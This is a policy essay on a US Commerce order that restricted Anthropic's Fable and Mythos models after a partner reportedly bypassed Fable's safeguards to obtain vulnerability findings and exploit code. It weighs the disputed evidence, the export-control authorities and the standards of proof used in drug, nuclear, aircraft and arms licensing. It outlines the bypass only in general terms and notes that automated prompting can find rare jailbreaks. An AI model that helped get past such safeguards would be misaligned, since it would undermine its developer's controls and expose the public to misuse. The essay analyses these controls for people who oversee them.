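David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber skills of Mythos. He said the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputes the seriousness of the bypass and describes the government's demand differently.

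| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass did | Opened the way to the cyber skills that Fable's guardrails were supposed to block | Got Fable to do routine defensive work on flawed code |
| How serious it was | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", in Sacks' words | It exposed a few minor flaws that other public models also find |
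| What officials asked for | A fix or a withdrawal, which Amodei refused | Withdrawal of both models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| Why the order followed | Anthropic put a consumer product before safety | The government misunderstood what the technique showed |

The accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to act and that Fable stayed available until the letter arrived. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". Anthropic could have paused access that afternoon, as the shutdown that evening showed, but a fix was less realistic because the company did not announce one until 18 days later.

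Anthropic would have lost a few days of business if it had paused while officials looked at the evidence. But the company says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the problem, though it had separately reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It warned that if governments recalled models for narrow bypasses, developers could release almost nothing, because every safeguard now in use can be bypassed in this way. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

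### The evidence each side disclosed

The government disclosed almost nothing about the basis for the order. Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings, and Amazon's report is not public. When members of Congress asked Kessler in July about reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, he answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation and that CAISI, the testing office in the Commerce Department, does this kind of assessment. He did not say what CAISI had found or when.

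Anthropic gave more detail, though it also had the most to gain. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement didn't mention this code, which is closer to what the administration said it feared.

Anthropic then repeated the tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This test is strong evidence that Amazon's results gave an attacker nothing new, and outsiders with access to the report could repeat it.

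Only one outside expert is known to have read the report. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government, to review it. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), she concluded that the researchers had obtained ordinary help with repairing software, which defenders need every day. According to thezvi, she said the code contained either published flaws or flaws the researchers had planted. On her account, the researchers did not show Fable finding an unknown flaw in real software.

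An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't answer her technical points. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They argued that other models could do the same work, but most of the signatories had not seen the report.

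A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same help to locate weaknesses. Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could match Fable on the tasks in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show how much the technique would yield on harder code, where the underlying model is better than its rivals. The administration's concern makes most sense for that harder code, because a gap in the safeguards may matter even if the first people to exploit it found nothing valuable.

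thezvi proposes a test that would settle the matter. Testers would take a real flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, then see whether the bypass gave Fable's users the same ability. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos, but neither it nor the government has published such a test.

### What standard Commerce applied

Commerce announced no standard. The closest thing to one is an official's remark to Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

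This is a version of the capability theory of control, under which a sensitive skill is reason enough to restrict a model. Anthropic and the open letter's signatories relied on the incremental-risk theory and asked what the bypass added to tools that attackers already had. The two sides could agree on every result in Amazon's report and still disagree about the order. The official's standard also fits poorly with the bypass as the reason for acting, because if Mythos-level skill was enough, the government could have objected when Anthropic announced the launch.

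On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what threshold of evidence Commerce had applied, which tests it had relied on, and whether it had judged other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They set a deadline of 26 June for his answers, the day Commerce eased the order.

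### The partial easing of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. Allies also pressed for access. According to reports collected by thezvi, the British prime minister asked for an exemption for his country's citizens and companies but did not get one. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts their number at more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could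 use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

Fable 5 stayed blocked, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. The decision makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who would use the model, since a hundred known institutions are easier to monitor than the public. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", an export-control term for the danger that an item reaches someone who should not have it. But he didn't explain in the letter which safeguards had satisfied him or how Anthropic had dealt with Amazon's findings. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day.

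### The lifting of 30 June and Anthropic's undertakings

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but he did not say how officials had measured it.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's own account supports that prediction.

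Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see how its assessment supported the order, as Kessler suggested in July that it did. CAISI may have changed its mind, or officials may have worried more about the model's underlying capabilities than about its safeguards. CAISI has published nothing that shows which explanation is right.

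Spencer Fane, a law firm, lists three commitments in the letter of 30 June. Anthropic must look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company's own post is more specific and contains four undertakings:

- It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
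- It will tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These promises go further than Executive Order 14409, which lets a developer decide model by model whether to take part. The department had just shut down Anthropic's last frontier model, and Anthropic could hardly refuse it early access to the next one without breaking these promises.

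Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane observes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers were not party to the agreement and would get no more warning of a second shutdown than they got of the first.

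Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for grading bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. Based on the published facts, Amazon's technique would score low for what it added and high for how easily others could find it, since newspapers had described it within days. A shared scale would have given officials and Anthropic something specific to argue about on 12 June. However, the companies drafting it would gain from a lenient scale, and Commerce has not said it would follow one.

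### The authorities Commerce cited

Lutnick cited two legal provisions in the June order, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows "is-informed" letters about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order applied to people from every country, and Lutnick did not specify a military-intelligence use.

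Commerce could answer that restricting an online service by country would do little, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from Singapore or use an American's login. If Anthropic can't tell who its users are, only a worldwide restriction reliably keeps the model from the users the regulation targets. This is a serious argument, but it would apply equally to any capable model on the open internet, and Commerce did not restrict the others.

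The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the export regulations. It permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a new AI model better than the first provision does and isn't limited to a short list of countries. But the four House members wrote that the same section requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control, and they asked whether the department had complied.

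Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter needs no interagency review. That describes the procedure for such letters but doesn't address the members' reading of the statute. Commerce could act in an afternoon under the regulation, and it had a reason under the statute to apply the order worldwide. Whether it may use the regulation's fast procedure to issue an order with the statute's broad scope is an open legal question.

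### Weights, answers and access

Even if both provisions apply, Commerce needs an export to control. Rozenshtein considers three things that the export might be.

Model weights are the clearest candidate, because they are the technology itself. Giving them to a foreign employee in California is probably a deemed export, and the Harvard essay reaches the same conclusion. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which stay on its servers. A control on weights would mostly affect the company's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warns that these might include researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

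The export could also be the model's answers. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If the rules control certain hacking tools, instructions for building one could count as technology, and a foreign user who reads them has clearly received them. Under this theory, it doesn't matter whether the user ever obtains the model.

The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not specify a category of answers or a controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The theory also covers only a small share of what a chatbot writes. To justify banning all answers because some are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Rozenshtein concludes that the legal case for the blanket ban depends on whether the filters worked.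 The evidence about the bypass bears on that question, but the government has not disclosed it.

The remaining theory, access, is the broadest and treats letting a foreigner use the model as an export in itself. For foreigners inside the United States, the regulations count only a "release" of technology or source code as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Someone who types a question and reads the reply learns nothing directly about the weights.

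Commerce's best response is that access gradually reveals the technology through distillation. A rival can train its own system on a model's answers and acquire some of the model's skill without seeing the weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which they mostly can't. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the essay argues, then the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release either.

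The analogy is good but not perfect. If distillation is as practical as Anthropic's complaints suggest, Commerce can argue that distillation differs from slow reverse engineering. But that argument would apply to nearly every strong American model with foreign customers, so a court might ask why Commerce waited for a safeguard bypass and then restricted only two models.

The essay also says Anthropic could plausibly rely on an exception for widely disseminated software. This argument is harder to combine with the company's others, because Anthropic would be saying that the public already has the software after arguing that users never receive it.

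Other legal powers would not support the order any better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers law behind them protects "informational materials", and a company suing over the order argues that a model's answers qualify. Just Security concludes that the letter's form was familiar but its breadth "unprecedented". Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". Commerce has a good claim to authority over weights in foreign hands and an arguable one over particular answers. Its claim is weakest over ordinary use of the model, which the order stopped for millions of people.

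### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by bringing remote access under export controls. The House passed a bill to do so in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that cloud companies had relied for nearly 20 years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export.

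The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* adds remote access to the 2018 statute alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from another location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could then require licences for such access and penalise companies that provide it without a licence.

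If a court accepted that model weights are an item under US jurisdiction, the definition would seem to cover a person in Paris who queries a model in Virginia. It would also seem to cover a foreign student in Boston who does the same, since her laptop and the server are in different places. Commerce would no longer have to argue that she had received any technology. The bill would not itself require a licence for any model, so Commerce would still have to impose that requirement.

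The sponsors had rented chips in mind. In the debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga said of Chinese buyers, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Representative Michael Baumgartner, another supporter, said the bill covered users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its text covers every foreign person. The main limit is that the Secretary must find a risk, and the bill sets no standard of proof for that finding. Commerce must keep Congress informed of planned rules but does not have to wait for its approval.

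Anthropic's side can also cite the bill's author, Representative Michael Lawler, who told the House during the debate that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items". If he was right, Commerce claimed a power in June that the House had voted to create in January. A government lawyer would answer that legislators often pass bills to remove doubt, and that remarks made in 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The government would have more difficulty explaining Commerce's own long-standing advice on cloud services.

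The Remote Access Security Act went to the Senate Banking Committee, and a bipartisan group of senators sponsors a companion version. In late November, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still described the bill as passed only by the House. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other export bills to the annual defence package. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse in January with the other pending bills unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it.

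## Standards of proof in drug, nuclear, aircraft and arms-export licensing

Commerce never announced how strong its evidence against Fable had to be. Officials who license drugs, reactors, aircraft and arms exports work under written standards, some more than sixty years old. These standards differ in strictness and in what they assess, since a drug regulator judges the product while an export official mostly judges the buyer.

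### Drugs

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency decides whether the drug is safe and effective for the uses on the proposed label.

In U.S. drug licensing, inconclusive evidence counts against the company. Title 21 of the U.S. Code requires the FDA to refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe," or if there is too little information to tell. Under the 1938 statute, a company could begin selling a drug after a waiting period unless the FDA objected. Congress reversed this default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, and also began to require proof that drugs work.

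To show that a drug is safe, the company must have run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", with no numerical target. To show that it is effective, the company needs "substantial evidence", which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the purpose of such studies is to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as an illness that clears up by itself, the placebo effect or a biased observer. Researchers usually do this by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment.

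For decades the FDA generally interpreted substantial evidence as two such trials. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial could be enough if the company also had "confirmatory evidence", for example data on how the drug works in the body. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 onward, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one.

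Early in 2026, two FDA leaders, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that a single trial would become the default for drug approval. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports the objection that this policy conflicted with recent rejections in which the agency had asked for more evidence. Both men later left the FDA. The agency's revised draft guidance, issued in June, promotes the single-trial route but sets no new default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026). Reviewers still judge each drug on the strength of its evidence as a whole.

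The statutory test for a drug's effectiveness, "substantial evidence", has hardly changed since 1962, but the number of trials needed to meet it has fallen. A government that used the same phrase for AI would therefore gain little until it also wrote guidance on which tests count.

The FDA also weighs risks against benefits, so it will accept side effects in a drug for a fatal cancer that it would never accept in a headache pill. In its notice for the June draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA adds that somewhat greater uncertainty about effectiveness may be justified in some critical settings, because the agency could otherwise reject or delay a treatment that works. Reviewers can make these comparisons because trials measure both the benefits and many of the risks in the same patients.

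Two procedural rules in the statute would be useful for AI because they let a company know what it must show before it pays for its main trials. The company can ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design and size of those trials. Once testing begins, the agency can't change the agreement without the company's consent, unless the director of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness.

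The other rule covers clinical holds, in which the FDA halts a trial. The agency can do so at any time if it finds an unreasonable risk to participants, but it must confirm the decision in writing and specify the information behind it. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic contained no such explanation.

### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may run a particular reactor at a particular site. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Before granting an operating licence, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public. This test appears in the eCFR's *Issuance of operating license* and again in the newer rules for advanced reactors, which also require the NRC to find that the company is technically qualified and that the licence would not be "inimical to the common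 defense and security".

The NRC's *Burden of proof* rule places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order", unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. A company applying for a licence therefore has to prove its case, and NRC staff have to prove theirs if they want to order changes at an operating plant. In June, Commerce was in the staff's position because it wanted to stop a product that people were already using, so under the NRC's rule it would have had to make the case against Fable.

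"Reasonable assurance" means less than certainty. For example, when AmerGen sought to extend the life of its Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, part of the steel shell around the reactor had corroded. Opponents argued that because nobody knew exactly how fast the shell was corroding, AmerGen should measure its thickness more often than planned. The licensing board found that the planned measurements, together with the rest of the maintenance programme, provided reasonable assurance that the shell would keep its safety margin (NRC, 2007). On appeal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added that reasonable assurance doesn't correspond to 95% confidence or any other percentage.

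AmerGen didn't have to resolve the uncertainty before getting its licence, because it could keep measuring the shell, which would corrode slowly enough to leave time to act. A reviewer could approve remote access to an AI model on similar grounds if the developer watches for misuse and can shut the model off quickly. This reasoning doesn't apply to published weights, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded if a later test finds a problem.

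Much of the evidence in nuclear licensing comes from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the estimates. This method is central to the NRC's new Part 53, a voluntary licensing route that the agency affirmed in March 2026. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, applicants under Part 53 also propose their own risk measures and targets. This suits unfamiliar reactor designs, but it gives applicants influence over the standard they must meet as well as the evidence.

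The NRC is loosening other requirements. In July 2026 it proposed changes that its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It also sped up its contested hearings in November. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls this the most significant change to the NRC's procedures since 2004.

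A separate NRC rule lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that critics feared the military's data might be classified and that its risk thresholds might differ from civilian ones. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. A reviewer can use another agency's measurements without adopting its conclusions, but it needs experts who can tell whether those measurements apply to the new reactor. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had been losing its most experienced people.

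### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets each published requirement. If the manufacturer succeeds, the FAA must issue a certificate unless it finds that some feature makes the aircraft unsafe.

The standard for aircraft systems is partly numerical. The FAA guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failures by severity and gives a rough upper limit on the average probability of each.

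| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or distress and possible injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

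Regulators derived the limit for catastrophic failures from accident records. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a design might have about 100 catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft of one design each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in total, and a given failure at this limit would have about a 9% chance of ever happening.

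Test flights cannot confirm such a figure, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead measure how often parts fail and calculate the odds of dangerous combinations. If a pump and its backup each fail independently in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That calculation is wrong if one burst pipe can disable both pumps, so the design must also ensure that no single failure causes a catastrophe.

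The FAA treats the numbers as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and manufacturers must justify the assumptions behind them. After two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, Congress told the agency to emphasise clear documentation of how systems fail and how quickly pilots must respond.

The FAA also accepts that engineers can't test every state of a complex system. For such systems, the manufacturer can use "development assurance", a disciplined process for defining what the system must do, checking that these requirements are complete, and verifying that the design meets them. The more serious the possible failure, the more rigorous the process must be.

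As in the FAA's process, an AI developer could show a reviewer how carefully it worked instead of trying to test every possible prompt. A developer could follow that process more easily for the safeguards around a model than for the model itself, because aircraft engineers write down what each system should do before building it, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it.

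### Presumptions in US export licensing

Export officials usually assume that an item would be dangerous in the wrong hands and ask who will receive it. The exporter names the customer and the intended use. Officials check this against intelligence that the exporter may never see.

The Commerce Department often announces in advance whether it is inclined to approve or deny export licences for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under a presumption of approval, the government bears the burden of finding a reason to refuse the licence. For goods controlled on national security grounds, Commerce's policy for most destinations is to approve the export unless there is a "significant risk" that the goods will end up in a listed country of concern, such as China.

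Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the exporter gives a strong reason for an exception. Commerce applies this standard to many companies on its Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have applied it to the weights of powerful closed models.

Under case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption for or against granting a license. They weigh the factors in the regulations, which often leave open whether to grant the license if the evidence is evenly balanced. This flexibility is useful when customers differ widely, but exporters find the results hard to predict.

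A presumption assigns the burden of proof but rarely specifies how much evidence is enough to meet it. Under a presumption of denial, the burden falls on the exporter. The Commerce Department can also change the presumption while keeping an item on the control list. In January 2026, it moved some advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The State Department, which licenses arms exports, has even more discretion. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations allow it to refuse an export for the sake of world peace, national security or foreign policy, or whenever refusal is "otherwise advisable". Almost any reason would satisfy that wording, so an applicant has little to prove or disprove.

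### "Clear risk" and "overriding risk" in arms exports

European governments have committed to more specific tests. Under the EU's Common Position on arms exports, a member state must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the equipment "might be used" for internal repression or serious violations of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Britain's Strategic Export Licensing Criteria contain a very similar test.

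"Might be used" means that officials don't have to predict that the buyer will misuse the weapons, but "clear" means that they need evidence of the danger, such as the buyer's past conduct with similar equipment. British ministers told Parliament in 2014 that they would not refuse a licence over a "purely theoretical risk".

Britain applied the test in September 2024, when Foreign Secretary David Lammy suspended about 30 of roughly 350 licences for arms exports to Israel. He said there was a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law, but he did not claim to have decided whether it had already broken that law. He exempted parts for the international F-35 fighter programme despite this risk.

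The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires a government to first assess whether the buyer could use the arms to commit or assist serious abuses, and to consider what could reduce the danger. The government must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty does not define "overriding", and member governments have interpreted it differently. Switzerland declared that it would refuse if the harm was more likely than not, even after precautions, while New Zealand interprets the phrase as a "substantial" risk. Others weigh the danger against the arms' possible contribution to peace and security.

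If officials put the chance of serious misuse at 30%, they could reasonably call that a clear or substantial risk and refuse the export, but the Swiss interpretation would not oblige them to. In both systems, officials must identify a risk before the duty to refuse applies, so a lack of evidence favours approval, whereas under American drug law it favours refusal.

### Encryption

Encryption software is the closest precedent for exporting something as easy to copy as a model. Until 1996, the US government controlled most of it as a munition because it could prevent American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages.

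The main limit was the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In the early 1990s, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but they needed individual permission for most stronger products.

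Faster computers soon undermined the limit. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to allow exports of 56-bit products if the companies promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Later that year the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

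In January 2000 the Commerce Department began letting companies export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most countries after a one-time review of the product. A company sent officials a technical description and, once the review was complete, could sell to eligible customers without a licence for each sale. Publishers of freely available source code only had to notify the government. From 2010, companies could classify many ordinary products themselves and report on them once a year.

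The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption partly because American companies were losing business to foreign companies that also sold strong encryption. This is an example of the incremental-risk theory, since a ban on American exports denied little to buyers who could get the same protection elsewhere. Online shopping and banking also needed strong encryption, so the controls weakened the security of ordinary users.

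A one-time review is attractive for AI because officials examine the product once instead of examining every customer, but this was easier to do for encryption. Officials could use key length to estimate roughly how much computing an eavesdropper needed to break a sound product by trying every key, while training compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do. A company also had to return for another review if it changed the product's encryption functions, and it knew when it had done so. But a model can gain new abilities from further training, better prompts or the tools a customer connects to it, and its developer may not know about all of them.

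### The regimes compared

| Regime | Question decided | Evidential threshold | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Is the drug safe and effective for its labelled use? | Adequate safety tests and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness | Applicant | Controlled trials |
| US reactors | Can the plant run without endangering the public? | "Reasonable assurance" | Applicant | Engineering analysis and risk assessment |
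| US aircraft | Does the design meet published requirements? | Compliance with each requirement, including failure limits | Applicant | Analysis and ground, flight or simulator tests |
| US dual-use exports | May this item go to this recipient? | Often unstated | Depends on the presumption | Customer's identity, stated use and intelligence |
| UK and EU arms exports | Might the recipient misuse the arms? | "Clear risk" requires refusal | Those who oppose the export | Recipient's record and intelligence |
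| Arms Trade Treaty | Could the arms contribute to serious abuses? | "Overriding risk" requires refusal | Those who oppose the export | Recipient's record and possible precautions |
| US encryption from 2000 | Does the product qualify for export without individual licences? | Published product and customer categories | Applicant, until the review is complete | Technical description |

In the drug, nuclear and aircraft regimes, the applicant bears the burden of proof and can meet it because the question is narrow. A drug company tests a fixed chemical on patients who resemble its future customers, for one disease at a time. An aircraft manufacturer can list the ways a pump might fail and knows how pilots will use the aircraft. A general-purpose model has no single use or stable set of users. The same model may help a student with homework and a hospital with billing, and a customer may later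 connect it to factory controls.

Drug licensing is a partial precedent for approving an AI model without testing every use. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for uses that aren't on its label, so the FDA approves drugs without testing everything people will do with them. But trials have already shown the drug's basic side effects, and a trained doctor chooses the other uses, whereas anyone with an account can find a new use for a model.

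The aircraft regime's failure rates are even harder to apply to AI models, because they cover accidental failures and people can make a model fail on purpose. Suppose only one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Users would rarely find one by accident, but an attacker can have a computer send a million prompts and then share the one that works. Regulators also derived their limit of one in a billion from decades of accident records, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

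Arms-export officials deal with deliberate misuse, and they can apply a test such as "clear risk" without accident statistics. But they assess a named buyer, and a developer releasing a model to the public can't name its users. The comparison works better for staged release, in which a developer first serves a list of chosen organisations. Commerce took this approach when it partly eased the June order.

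### Carpenter and Ezell on an "FDA for AI"

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the drug comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

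One difficulty in licensing AI models is defining the product. A drug is a specific molecule at a specific dose, but developers update models, and customers adapt them and add tools. AISI, for example, tested two versions of Mythos Preview. A reviewer could approve a particular version with particular safeguards, but developers would then need a new decision for every significant update.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty, in which people can't assign reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes. A drug trial measures the rate of side effects, but nobody knows the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Supporters of licensing can answer that this uncertainty is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, who chose to build the model. But if no available test would allow the developer to meet that burden, the licence requirement becomes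 a ban.

Their other two objections concern who suffers the harm and who controls it. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the patient who takes it, whereas AI can harm people who never used the model, which a trial on volunteers would not measure. Responsibility is also spread among the company that trains a model, those that adapt it and those that sell services built on it, so regulators who approve the first company's model may learn little about what the others do.

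Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They think governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and developing better tests. A government that introduces a licence before it has reliable tests would have to decide on weak evidence, but if it waits, developers may have little reason to produce the tests.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stresses that drug companies produce evidence because they can't sell without it, while large technology firms can often treat fines as a routine cost. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* gives an early example from medicine. In 1916, before drugs needed approval, officials found that Clark Stanley's "snake oil" was mostly mineral oil, and he paid a fine of $20. The AI Now Institute draws lessons from the FDA but doesn't treat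 it as a "road map" for AI.

Other writers disagree about whether to license AI at all. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, suggest a government licence for deploying frontier models widely, and possibly for developing them. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose licensing in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*.

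By July 2026 the Cato Institute (2026) was arguing that Executive Order 14409 might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, though not formally. It complained that nobody knew what had made the withheld models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. This is a strong objection to how officials handled those models but a weaker one to drug-style approval, because the FDA can refuse a drug only on one of seven grounds that Congress listed in statute.

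## How much proof to require for a frontier model

No US statute specifies how strong the evidence of danger must be before the government may stop the release or export of a frontier model. One way to choose that threshold, based on decision theory, is to compare the harm from approving a dangerous model with the harm from refusing a safe one.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that releasing a model causes a particular severe harm, and L the loss if it does. Let B be the benefit that people lose if the reviewer refuses a model that would have been safe. Approving the model has an expected cost of pL. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because a refusal wastes the benefit only if the model was safe. The reviewer should refuse when pL is greater than (1 − p)B. Solving for p gives the cut-off:

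p* = B / (B + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model would bring $2 billion of benefits and that a disaster would cost $100 billion. The reviewer should then approve the model only if the chance of disaster is below 2/102, or just under 2%. At a 1% chance, approval has an expected cost of $1 billion and refusal has an expected cost of $1.98 billion in lost benefits, so the reviewer should approve. At 3%, approval costs $3 billion and refusal $1.94 billion, so the reviewer should refuse, even though the model is 97% likely to be safe.

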